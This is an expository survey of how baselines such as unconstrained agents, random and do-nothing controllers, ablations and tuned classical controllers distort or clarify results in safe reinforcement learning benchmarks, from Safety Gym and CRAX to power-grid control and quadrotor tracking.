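If training always found the best policy, no safe method could earn a higher return than an unconstrained agent, so a ratio above 1 means the unconstrained agent did not learn its task well. In Safety Gym's Point environments, TRPO earned 1.436 times PPO's return, although both algorithms ignore safety constraints. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.565 relative to PPO, but would have scored roughly 0.39 relative to TRPO.

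*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a successor to Safety Gym, and some of its scores are much stranger. It also divides returns by PPO's, but it divides costs by the limit, so any cost up to 1 is safe. This avoids the near-zero divisors that can distort Safety Gym's violation score. In the task where the Point robot pushes a box, the safe method RCPO scored a return of 5.30 at a cost of 0.94. CPO and another safe method, CUP, also stayed within the limit and scored returns above 2. PPO, which had no constraint on hazards, incurred 2.31 times the allowed cost but earned less than a fifth of RCPO's return, because it had not learned to push the box well.

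A single task can change which method has the higher average return. Over the benchmark's 20 navigation tasks, RCPO's published returns average 0.78 and TRPO-Lagrangian's average 0.64. Without the Point robot's box-pushing task, RCPO's average falls to 0.55, below TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.63.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. On the second level of the goal-reaching task in CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that unconstrained PPO achieved a return of 30.0 with a cost of 97.3. Two safe methods, P3O and FOCOPS, achieved returns of 64.1 and 73.3 with costs just under 25. With PPO as the baseline, safety would appear to more than double the return. Tomilin and colleagues say only that PPO gives a rough sense of the return achievable when safety is ignored, but on this task it underestimates that return, since both safe methods exceeded it.

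### Speed limits taken from the baseline

In Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, simulated robots run forward and incur a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit. The limit is half the top speed that PPO reached after a million training steps, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation page.

This rule almost guarantees that an unconstrained agent will look dangerous. The reward encourages speed, so PPO runs well above half its top speed whenever it can. On the Ant robot, its cost was about 958 steps out of 1,000, or 38 times the limit of 25. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost in the velocity tasks by 98% and the reward by 45%. Both figures follow largely from how the speed limit was chosen, because an agent that learns to run at half of PPO's speed will have almost no cost and will lose about half of its reward for running.

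The rule also makes the limit depend on how well the reference agent was trained. If PPO trained badly and ran slowly, a limit of half its top speed forbids speeds that a competent agent reaches easily. The documentation lists two versions of the limits, in meters per second.

| Robot | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 |
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 |
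| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 |

The page gives no reason for the changes. If the same rule produced both versions, the top speed of the swimmer's reference agent rose from about 0.10 to 0.46. A hopper moving at a steady 0.5 is unsafe on every step under the first limit and safe under the second, while a humanoid moving at 2 changes from safe to unsafe. The limits are not based on the speed at which a robot would fall over or hurt somebody.

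Sources also disagree about how long the reference agent was trained. Another version of Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* gives ten million steps instead of one million. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) repeats the smaller number, while *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) repeats the larger. A PPO agent may run much faster after ten times the training, so these descriptions aren't enough to recover the limits. Researchers can instead copy the official numbers, as *V-OCBF* (2025) does, which at least keeps their results comparable.

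CRAX also uses Safety-Gymnasium's current speed limits at its easiest level. Tomilin and colleagues label these limits as 1.0 times the baseline, but according to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation they are already half of a PPO agent's top speed. The limits at the hardest level are half as high. After 500 million training steps, CRAX's own PPO agent had a cost of 1,153 per episode on the easiest version of the humanoid task.

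### What counts as safe and what counts as winning

CRAX appeared in June 2026 and runs on graphics processors, which made it fast enough for Tomilin and colleagues to train each of eight algorithms for 500 million steps, with ten seeds, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Three of the tasks are navigation: reaching goals, circling a point and pushing a block. In the other five, a robot runs under a speed limit, crouches beneath a low ceiling, steps between hazard zones, walks with certain feet off the ground or reaches for a target with an arm. The cost limit is 25 for every task and difficulty level.

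PPO is the unconstrained agent. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed weight of 1. PPOLag is the PPO-Lagrangian of Safety Gym, and PPOPID adjusts the same penalty weight with a feedback controller to reduce swings in the cost. PPOSauté adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations. P3O raises a penalty for as long as the policy breaks the cost limit. FOCOPS restricts how far each update may move the policy. CRPO updates the policy to raise the reward when the cost is within the limit and to lower the cost when it is not.

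An algorithm wins in an environment if it has the highest reward of all those whose average cost is below the limit.

| Algorithm | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
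| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

PPO, which ignores safety, won on two tasks in the safety benchmark: the easiest crouching task and the middle level of the stepping task. Its costs of 20.2 and 21.8 were within the limit, so it won by earning the highest reward. Such an environment ranks algorithms by reward and provides little evidence about their safety.

Whether an ordinary learner breaks a limit also depends on its algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues trained a second unconstrained algorithm, SAC, on four of the easiest environments, and it broke the limit on all of them. One was the crouching task, which PPO had passed and which would have seemed trivially safe if only PPO had been tested.

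PPOCost's results support Ray and colleagues' argument against including safety in the reward. A weight of 1 was enough in seven of the eight easiest environments but in only two of the hardest, and nobody could have known this before training. PPOCost still belongs among the baselines because it sometimes beats more sophisticated methods. It did best on the hardest stepping task, with a reward of 4,303 against 2,098 for the next-best safe algorithm.

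PPOLag was safe most often, in 96% of environments, but its rewards were often very low. On the hardest goal-reaching task, it earned a reward of 7.0, while P3O earned 56.0 and was also safe. On the hardest block-pushing task, PPOLag earned 5.8, compared with 40.8 for FOCOPS.

The percentages don't distinguish small violations of the cost limit from large ones. PPOLag and PPOCost were each safe in 88% of the easiest environments, failing in one. In the environment where it failed, PPOLag had a cost of 25.3, while PPOCost had a cost of 150.8 in its own failure. On the easiest goal-reaching task, FOCOPS earned the most reward of any algorithm, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was over the limit, so PPOLag won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Another set of training runs could easily reverse the order of two costs that close.

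An agent may also count as safe while accomplishing almost nothing. The hardest walking task requires a six-legged robot to keep four feet off the ground. Five algorithms had costs below 2 on this task, so they counted as safe. Four of them earned a reward of 0.0, and the fifth, P3O, ranked first with 0.1. PPO, which has no cost limit, earned 15.6.

The final scores don't show how often or how far a learner exceeded the safety limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured the average excess over the whole of training at level 1 for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS. P3O, the overall winner, had the largest excess of the four on every task except circling. On the humanoid speed task, its average excess was larger than the limit itself, though its final policy was safe. Such violations hardly matter when a policy is trained in a simulator, but they would matter a great deal if it learned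 on a real robot.

### Tuning and seeds

Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and warned readers not to treat the results as each algorithm's best. CRAX shows how much this warning matters. PPO, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all have a setting called the clip, which limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of an action. The main CRAX results use a clip of 0.3, a library default that the library's developers had tuned for unconstrained running robots.

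Tomilin and colleagues then tried other values on the easiest block-pushing task. At 0.3, the three methods earned between 25 and 34. At 0.1, they earned between 81 and 82, and their costs stayed within about one unit of the limit. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, earned 50.3 with its standard settings and at most 71.2 in any configuration they tried. Changing a setting unrelated to safety therefore moved all three methods from well behind FOCOPS to well ahead of it. Block pushing accounts for half of FOCOPS's six wins, so a different default might also have changed the overall ranking.

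The tuned PPOLag also achieved a higher reward than the unconstrained agent. On this task, PPO with the default clip reached a reward of 64.5 at a cost of 228, while PPOLag with the lower clip reached 81.2 at a cost of 24.9 after fewer training steps. A fair comparison would tune the baseline as carefully as the method meant to outperform it.

Chance variation between training runs can also change rankings. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the eight easiest environments and calculated how precisely fewer seeds would have estimated the mean score. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean in either direction. This fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, then declined only slowly. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and still about 30% on the hardest.

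Results from a few seeds can also look more reliable than they are. On block pushing and the arm task, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20. Safety Gym's scores come from three seeds per environment. Averaging over 18 environments removes some noise from its overall table, but the ranking in any single environment is weak evidence.

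The clip experiment used only three seeds, on one of the tasks where three seeds can give misleading results. Its result is still unlikely to be due to chance, because three algorithms improved by similar amounts and an intermediate clip of 0.2 gave intermediate rewards, between 67 and 75.

### Changing the rivals' limits

A researcher who proposes a new method also decides how to run the old ones. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, propose a safety filter that corrects a policy's actions while it learns. Before training begins, the method fits a model of the robot's motion to a million recorded transitions. The filter then predicts where each proposed action would lead. It uses a safety margin $h(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and requires

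$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1.$$

The rule is that the safety margin may shrink by at most a fraction α per step, so a robot that starts safe and follows it can approach the boundary but not cross it. For a speed limit, the margin can be the limit minus the current speed, as in *V-OCBF*. If an action would break the rule, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies it, with an allowance for errors in the model. When no action satisfies the rule, the filter allows a small breach but penalizes it heavily.

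The filter is meant to prevent all violations, while the three algorithms it is compared with (PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS) are normally trained to keep average cost below some positive limit. Narava and colleagues therefore set those limits to zero, which they describe as making the comparison fair. This is reasonable because, with a limit of 25, an algorithm may speed on 25 steps in every episode, and a graph of violations would count those permitted steps against it.

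A limit of zero changes how a Lagrangian method works, however. In its simplest form, each update changes the penalty weight according to the cost $C$ and the limit $d$, with a step size η:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big).$$

When $d$ is 25, λ falls whenever the cost drops below 25, and the policy can recover some reward. When $d$ is 0, $C-d$ is never negative, so λ cannot fall. Developers had designed and tuned the rival methods for a penalty that can rise and fall, and Narava and colleagues do not describe retuning them for the new limit.

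The comparison used three of Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, with five seeds and a million training steps. CAPSULE had fewer violations than its rivals on all three. TRPO-Lagrangian had the most on Hopper, along with higher rewards. The paper plots violations as curves without giving totals, so the direction of the result is better supported than its size. In Ji and colleagues' tests, TRPO-Lagrangian's costs on the same three robots were 0.71, 0.77 and 1.01 times the ordinary limit, roughly as expected for a method that aims at that limit. The altered limit or the short training in the CAPSULE comparison may partly explain why TRPO-Lagrangian did worse there.

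The comparison was also uneven because CAPSULE starts with a million transitions, as many as the other methods use in their whole training, and the paper mentions no similar head start for them. The violation curves would also leave out any speeding that happened while those transitions were being collected.

Narava and colleagues also left out other methods designed for hard safety. They explain that such methods usually need known dynamics, human intervention or a backup policy prepared in advance for dangerous situations, and have had little success with complex robots. But CAPSULE also needs something in advance, its recorded data, and the excluded methods are its closest competitors. For a speed limit, a backup policy might only need to slow the robot down without letting it fall. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a filter leads to fewer violations than methods that control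 an average, but it doesn't test whether this filter is better than other filters.

### Imitation and prompting as baselines

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that does not use an unconstrained agent, simulates a city in which a robot follows pavements and crossings to a destination. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, chooses each action while pedestrians and cars keep moving. On the hardest setting, eight current models reached the destination in 94.1% of episodes but avoided all collisions, hazards and traffic violations in only 0.7%. When Xu and colleagues froze the simulated world during each decision, collisions fell from 40.7 to 3.3 per episode, and a different model had the fewest. A baseline measured in a frozen world therefore cannot replace one measured in a moving world.

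They then trained a smaller model by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded episodes instead of acting during training. The first version learned from 105 episodes driven by a scripted expert, a route planner with privileged access to the simulator's data, including every pedestrian's velocity. A second version also learned from 120 episodes driven by the first. The two baselines were the same model trained to imitate the expert and the same model with a prompt and no training. Every controller had a three-second delay before each action. The test had 16 tasks on two unfamiliar maps, and each controller ran every task twice, for a total of 32 episodes.

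| Controller | Reached destination | Collisions per 100 m | Collisions with vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 25.0% | 17.8 | 10 |
| Imitation, likeliest action | 34.4% | 13.3 | 8 |
| Imitation, sampled action | 87.5% | 6.7 | 4 |
| Offline learning, expert data | 78.1% | 3.7 | 7 |
| Offline learning, expert and own data | 87.5% | 2.0 | 4 |

The prompted model had 8.9 times as many collisions per 100 m as the best policy, and the policy trained by imitation had 3.4 times as many. The comparison with imitation is much more informative, because the prompted model had no training for the task and reached its destination only a quarter of the time.

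The imitation baseline scored very differently depending on how it chose actions. At crossings with signals, the imitating policy gave waiting a slightly higher probability than moving, so it sometimes waited forever if it always took the most likely action. When it instead picked actions at random according to their probabilities, it got across, and its collision rate halved. Xu and colleagues used this stronger version for their main comparison. With the weaker version, they could have reported a nearly sevenfold reduction in collision rate using the same trained network.

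The 3.4-fold improvement also combines the effects of a different learning method and more data. With expert data alone, offline learning reduced collisions by a factor of 1.8 compared with imitation, though it reached the destination less often. The extra 120 episodes reduced collisions by a further factor of about 1.9. So roughly half of the improvement, in proportional terms, came from data that the imitating policy never had. The results do not include the expert's own collision rate, which would have shown how many of the remaining collisions a better-informed controller could avoid.

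Some of the gap to the prompted model reflects time the robot spends standing in the crowd, where people can walk into it. The prompted model advanced 0.62 m per decision and the best policy 2.94 m. With a three-second delay per decision, the robot would wait about 480 seconds over 100 m with the prompted model and about 100 seconds with the best policy.

The last column is the published averages multiplied by the 32 episodes. Vehicle collisions are the most serious kind in this simulator and end the episode at once. The best policy and the sampled imitation policy each had four vehicle collisions, so the whole 3.4-fold reduction came from fewer collisions with other things. Four events are too few to show that the two policies are equally safe around cars, but there is no sign here that offline learning reduced vehicle collisions.

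## Random and do-nothing controllers as a check on the test

Random and do-nothing controllers have learned nothing about the task. If one of them completes a safety test without a failure, something other than learning must have kept it safe. The environment may hold few dangers, the allowed actions may exclude the dangerous ones, or a safety filter may correct bad choices.

The warehouse's random controller collided in 60% of episodes. Suppose engineers add a filter that brakes whenever the robot gets close to an obstacle, and the random controller's collision rate drops to 1%. A learned policy that also collides in 1% of episodes with the filter on may deliver more boxes, but the evaluators would have to run it with the filter off to find out whether its own choices are safe.

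### A quadcopter that random choices did not crash

In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind on a simulated quadcopter that flies to a point and hovers there. Their policy picks an entry from a fixed table of gains rather than commanding the motors directly. Gains are the numbers that set how strongly a feedback controller reacts to errors in position, speed and so on. Tsai and colleagues designed the table so that every entry keeps the errors within a safe region.

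They then tested the trained policy in four forms. The greedy form always picks the gains with the highest learned value. Two others pick gains at random on 10% and 30% of decisions, respectively, and the last picks at random every time. Each flight lasted 10 seconds, or 1,000 steps.

| Choice of gains | Average reward | Gain switches per flight | Largest pitch angle | Unsafe endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
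| Greedy | −1,872.67 | 26.8 | 18.0° | 0 |
| 10% random | −1,913.58 | 206.3 | 18.0° | 0 |
| 30% random | −2,143.43 | 514.8 | 18.3° | 0 |
| Fully random | −2,352.84 | 987.3 | 18.8° | 0 |

Random choice made the reward about a quarter worse and produced 37 times as many switches, but it caused no crashes. The reward includes a penalty for each switch, so the extra switching accounts for part of the decline. Tsai and colleagues conclude that safety comes mainly from the table of gains and that learning improves efficiency. Without the random controller for comparison, readers might have credited the learned policy with both safety and efficiency.

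Each form flew 40 times, for 160 flights in all. Forty flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7% for that form. Pooling all 160 flights lowers the limit to 1.9%, but only if the four forms have the same failure rate.

The random flights also test whether the system stays stable when the controller switches between sets of gains, though the paper does not stress this use. The proof treats one set of gains at a time, with a different measure of error for each, and switching between controllers that are each stable can still produce an unstable system. The random controller switched on almost every step, so it was a much harder test of switching than the learned policy, which switched 27 times.

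Two other null controllers would have helped. One would choose thrust and torque at random, without the table. If that controller also stayed safe, the task was easy, and the safety could not be credited to the table any more than to the policy. The other would keep the same gains for the whole flight. Tsai and colleagues argue that fixed gains are too conservative, but they did not fly a fixed-gain controller. Such a controller would never switch gains, and their results do not show that it would earn less reward.

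### Taking the safety filter away

An ablation study removes one part of a system to find out what that part does. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) did this for safety filters, also called run time assurance, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, using ten seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. They then tested every agent with and without the filter.

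In one task, a spacecraft must come within 20 m of another while moving slower than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit falls as it approaches, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. The filter used for the results below predicts what would happen if a backup controller took over after the next action. If the backup could no longer keep the spacecraft within its limits, the filter rejects the action and the backup takes over at once. The agents learned with PPO.

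| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Filter, learning from its corrections | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Agents trained with a filter and no penalty looked as good as any others when tested with the filter on, but with it off they docked a third of the time and broke a limit on 148 of the 176 steps in an average episode. Agents trained with a penalty and no filter did equally well with the filter on or off. An evaluator needs both comparisons, because testing without the filter reveals that an agent relies on it, and the results for penalty-trained agents show that this reliance was avoidable.

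Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes learn to depend on a filter, that the random seed affects whether they do, and that only training with a filter can cause this dependence. The table seems to contradict the last claim. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also fell from 73% to 27% when the filter was removed. A drop like this shows that an agent needs the filter, but showing that training created the need requires a comparison with agents trained without one.

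Survival time can completely hide an agent's reliance on a safety filter. In a pendulum-balancing task, episodes end at the first violation or after 200 steps. Every agent lasted all 200 steps with the filter on, but PPO agents that had learned from the filter's corrections lasted only 65 on average with it off. The study did not include a random controller behind the filter, which would have been an easy way to show that lasting 200 steps was no evidence that an agent had learned to act safely.

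Evaluators can also report how often the filter overrides the policy. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. In a pendulum version with a fixed waiting time, the filter overrode the policy on 80.6% of steps, so it determined most of the actions. The study also retrained its full method without the filter, and the average time between control updates, which the method is meant to lengthen, fell on all three tasks. On a cart balancing a pole, it fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds. But this experiment also removed the penalty for triggering the filter, and in the docking results that penalty alone had a large effect.

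Hamilton and colleagues ran their own comparison partly because, when they reran earlier studies of safe learning from the original code, they found that the ordinary agents had faced a harder problem. Some had to start from a wider range of positions, and some had to learn to recover from crashes that no real vehicle would survive. In other cases, only the safe method had been tuned. Once they corrected for these differences, almost all the reported improvements disappeared.

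### Doing nothing as the zero of a scale

Doing nothing scores zero in the L2RPN (Learning to Run a Power Network) competitions. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, describe the 2020 edition. An agent runs a simulated grid for a week in steps of five minutes, 2,016 in all, and the episode ends early if any consumers lose power. The score for each week depends on the cost of operating the grid, rescaled to fixed points:

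| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −100 | Immediate blackout |
| 0 | Same result as doing nothing |
| 80 | Week completed |
| 100 | Week completed with a further 20% saving in operating cost |

Most of the points above zero are for keeping the grid running. The final score is the average over 24 weeks, so a score of 40 could mean that an agent completed half the weeks and did no better than the do-nothing controller in the rest. Reports should therefore give the survival time for each week alongside the average.

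The organisers had used a similar zero point after the first competition. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) rescored the entries on a scale with doing nothing at the bottom and an oracle at the top. The organisers built the oracle by running many grid layouts in parallel.

A random controller would be a much worse zero point for scoring than a do-nothing controller, because an agent could beat it just by leaving the grid alone. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) includes two random controllers, one that disconnects a different random line at each step and one that keeps rearranging substations. Both interfere with a working grid. According to *PowRL* (2022), random actions can cause a blackout within a few steps, while doing nothing survives about 24% of the available time on the 2020 competition's scenarios, or about 40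 hours of each week.

Zero is still an easy score to beat. The organisers' expert system, which has no learned parts, scored about 25. Around 15 entrants beat it on the track where an opponent disconnects heavily loaded lines, and the winning agent, from Baidu, scored 59.26.

Simple greedy rules are harder to beat than random or do-nothing controllers. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* compares them with learned agents on a small grid of 14 substations, in episodes of about four weeks with no opponent.

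| Agent | Episodes completed | Time survived | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 20.9% | 0.06 ms |
| Greedy rule | 100% | 100% | 370 ms |
| Learned, standard settings | 78.6% | 87.3% | 2.0 ms |
| Learned, best settings combined | 94.0% | 96.9% | 2.7 ms |

The learned agents survived more than four times as long as the do-nothing controller but did worse than the greedy rule. However, they decide more than a hundred times faster than the greedy rule, and on a large grid that may determine whether the agents or the rule can be used.

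A learned agent can also beat a greedy rule. One scored slightly higher than an improved greedy rule in *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), which ran every agent on 24 scenarios with 30 seeds. But the ranking of greedy rules can change with the environment, so beating one rule on one grid is a fairly narrow result. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) found doing nothing worst in every environment, but the order of its two greedy rules changed. On a five-substation grid with an opponent, the first survived 83% of the time and the second 100%. On a 14-substation grid without an opponent, the first survived 96% of the time and the second 85%.

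Most of these agents also include doing nothing as part of their design, so it is unclear how much of a "learned" agent's score comes from learning. In the 14-substation experiments, the trained policy acts only when some line carries more than about 95% of its capacity. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the design paper for a later L2RPN competition, describes an agent that first tries doing nothing or reconnecting a line, and uses its neural network only if that does not help. The paper's reason is that simple rules keep the grid in good order in most situations.

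Agents come to rely on such rules much as they do on safety filters. One common rule returns the grid to its original layout whenever the lines are lightly loaded. Agents trained with a frequently triggered version completed 87.6% of episodes with the rule and 38.2% without it. Agents that had never used the rule completed 78.6%.

### Weakened versions of the same system

Researchers often compare a finished system with versions that lack a part or make some choices at random. Williams, Peiros and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning*, do this entirely in simulation for a policy that rolls an injured person from front to back. The policy chooses two places to hold the body and adjusts the force at each. It must not bend or twist the spine by more than about 10° in any direction.

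The weakened versions include one that picks its contact points at random and one that trained on a single body instead of many. Three more push where clinicians recommend, each with a constant force equal to the 5th, 50th or 95th percentile of force in successful rolls. Each controller made 100 attempts on each of five bodies.

| Controller | Rolls completed | Completed safely | Peak twist of the spine |
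|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 85.3% | 70.2% | 11.7° |
| Trained on one body | 81.3% | 63.7% | 9.4° |
| Random contact points | 51.5% | 4.0% | 18.6° |
| Constant force, strong | 79.7% | 0% | 27.4° |
| Constant force, medium | 3.0% | 0% | 2.1° |
| Constant force, weak | 0% | 0% | 0.01° |

The weakest push twists the spine least because the patient does not move, which makes it a do-nothing controller in all but name.

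The random contact points are more informative. Choosing them at random cut safe rolls from 70.2% to 4.0%, so where the controller holds the patient clearly matters. The evidence that training on many bodies helps is weaker. The gap of 6.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 5.8 even if all 500 attempts count as independent, and the attempts used only five bodies. One of those five was the body the lower-scoring version had trained on, which if anything helped it.

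Williams and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time and retrained the policy. Without the penalty for spinning the patient on the ground, the policy completed 69.7% of rolls and did so safely in 65.0%. So it completed about 5 rolls in 100 while breaking a safety limit, compared with 15 in 100 for the full policy. The full policy has the higher success rate, but a hospital most concerned about injuries during completed rolls might prefer the one trained without the penalty.

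The gain over a weakened version also depends on how much the weakening lowers performance. The original policy, which had never trained on patients with amputations, completed 19% of rolls for one type of left-leg amputation, and training on such patients raised this to 97%. For one type of right-leg amputation, the original policy completed 81% of rolls, and the rate was 80% after the same training.

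Comparisons like these show which parts a system needs, given the rest of its design, but not whether the design is good, because every version shares the same sensors, contact points and force limits. The manual technique described in the paper could have provided an outside baseline. First responders hold the patient's shoulder and hip, turn both together, then change grip when the patient is on one side and slow the descent. A constant push cannot do the last step, but an engineer could write a script that does. Williams and colleagues did not test one, so their results don't show whether the task needs learning.

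### Random search for failures

Random testing is also a baseline for methods that search for failures. Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many unusual inputs. For a control policy, the inputs are starting conditions, such as the terrain in front of a walking robot. Many fuzzing methods use past results to guide the search, and comparing them with random testing shows whether they find more failures.

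In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies often left out random testing. They ran random testing and five guided methods for 12 hours each on three simulated tasks, and repeated every search five times. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes.

| Method | Car climbing a hill | Two-legged robot | City driving |
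|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks and fourth on driving, where dangerous situations are harder to find by chance. On the two-legged robot, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 1.8% of the random ones, but random testing was fast enough to run more than three times as many tests. On a physical robot, where every test takes minutes whichever method chose it, QDFuzz would probably find more crashes.

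A guided search is designed to find failures, so these counts are not failure rates. They also include crashes with similar causes as separate crashes if they differ in starting condition or path. When Kang and colleagues grouped the driving crashes by behavior, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into two groups on average, and the 157 from random testing fell into about six.

The benchmark also uses a competent controller as a check. It counts a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completes the task from the same start, which shows that the crash was avoidable. The null controller checks for the opposite problem, a test so easy that a controller can pass it by doing nothing.

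Random testing proved most useful after the policies had been repaired. Kang and colleagues retrained the two-legged robot on the crashes that QDFuzz had found. The robot became better at surviving QDFuzz's search, which now found 1,414 crashes, down 41.5% from 2,418. But it became worse by the more neutral measure, random testing, which found 5,062 crashes, up 15% from 4,399.

### How far beating chance goes

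When an opponent attacks power lines on the 14-substation grid, doing nothing survives 1.9% of the episode, or about 13 hours. The best learned agent in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* lasted 8.6%, or about two and a half days on average. That is four and a half times as long, far more than chance would explain, but the grid still blacked out in every episode under both this agent and the greedy rule. No grid operator could use either unaided. Similarly, a treatment policy that beats random doses or no drug may be worse than the doctors it is meant to advise.

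## Quadrotor experiments with properly tuned classical controllers

A classical controller is a demanding baseline only if it is well tuned. Researchers often train a learned policy for millions of steps on the exact task they will score, then compare it with a classical controller left at its default settings. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde et al., 2025) measured how much this matters for quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors, by giving a classical and a learned controller the same objective, practice tasks and knowledge of the route. The gap between the two was much smaller than earlier papers had reported.

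### Two feedback loops and eight gains

The classical controller in these experiments is a geometric controller, which flies the drone with two feedback loops. A quadrotor can push only along its own vertical axis, so it has to tilt to move sideways. The outer loop compares the drone's position $p$ and velocity $v$ with the planned values $p_d$ and $v_d$, and works out the acceleration needed to return to the path. Leaving out gravity, this is

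$$a=-K_p\,(p-p_d)-K_v\,(v-v_d)+\ddot p_d .$$

The inner loop then tilts the drone so that its thrust points in the right direction, correcting errors in angle and rate of turn in the same way. Each loop has its own gains, such as $K_p$ and $K_v$ in the outer loop. Kunapuli and colleagues use the same gains for both horizontal directions, which leaves eight to choose.

The last term, $\ddot p_d$, is the acceleration of the planned path. Engineers call it a feedforward term because it acts before any error appears. Without it, the controller responds only after the drone has strayed, so it always lags slightly on bends. The inner loop has similar terms for how fast the drone will need to rotate.

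The learned controller is a neural network trained with PPO for 200 million simulated steps, which took about half an hour. Training adjusted about 276,000 parameters, while an automatic search chose the geometric controller's eight gains. Both optimized the same reward, which is 15 for perfect tracking and falls with errors in position, heading, speed and rotation. Both controllers received the next ten points of the path.

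### Three inequalities in earlier comparisons

Kunapuli and colleagues checked earlier work for three kinds of unequal treatment of learned and classical controllers. Researchers may tune only the learned policy for the objective used in the evaluation. They may train the policy to follow moving paths but tune the classical controller for hovering. Or they may give the policy the upcoming path but leave out the classical controller's feedforward terms.

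Their survey includes seven papers on learned quadrotor controllers, four of which had a geometric controller as a baseline.

| What the controller had | Classical baseline | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning for the scored objective | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Practice on moving paths | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Full use of the coming path | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The classical baselines in the four papers had none of these advantages, except that one made partial use of the upcoming path. Common practice probably explains much of this, since three of the five papers on classical control in the same survey did not tune for an objective either. In the table, only the first advantage was common. In three of the four comparisons, the learned policy was not trained on moving paths or given the upcoming path either.

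Kunapuli and colleagues then weakened their own classical controller in each of these ways and tested it on a quadrotor that has to keep the tip of its rigid arm on the path.

| Controller | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Classical, fully equipped | 13.79 |
| Classical, tuned for hovering | 13.70 |
| Classical, tuned by hand | 13.49 |
| Classical, no feedforward | 11.94 |
| Classical, integral term instead of feedforward | 11.52 |
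| Learned, fully equipped | 13.62 |

Some earlier papers replaced feedforward with an integral term, which pushes against accumulated error. Doing so here would have put learning ahead by 2.1 points, when the fully equipped classical controller actually leads by 0.17. Hand-tuning also reverses the order, but by much less, so missing feedforward is the most damaging of these handicaps when it affects only one side. The learned policy lost about as much when it could not see the upcoming path, falling to 11.56, so withholding the path from both sides hardly changes the comparison.

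### Tracking errors with equal treatment

The main comparison used 1,000 trials on curved paths, each starting with the drone off course. Position and heading errors are root-mean-square values over the flight, which give large errors extra weight.

| | Learned, plain | Classical, plain | Learned, with arm | Classical, with arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (maximum 15) | 14.20 | 13.45 | 13.62 | 13.79 |
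| Position error | 0.119 m | 0.158 m | 0.118 m | 0.136 m |
| Heading error | 0.274 rad | 0.483 rad | 0.487 rad | 0.405 rad |

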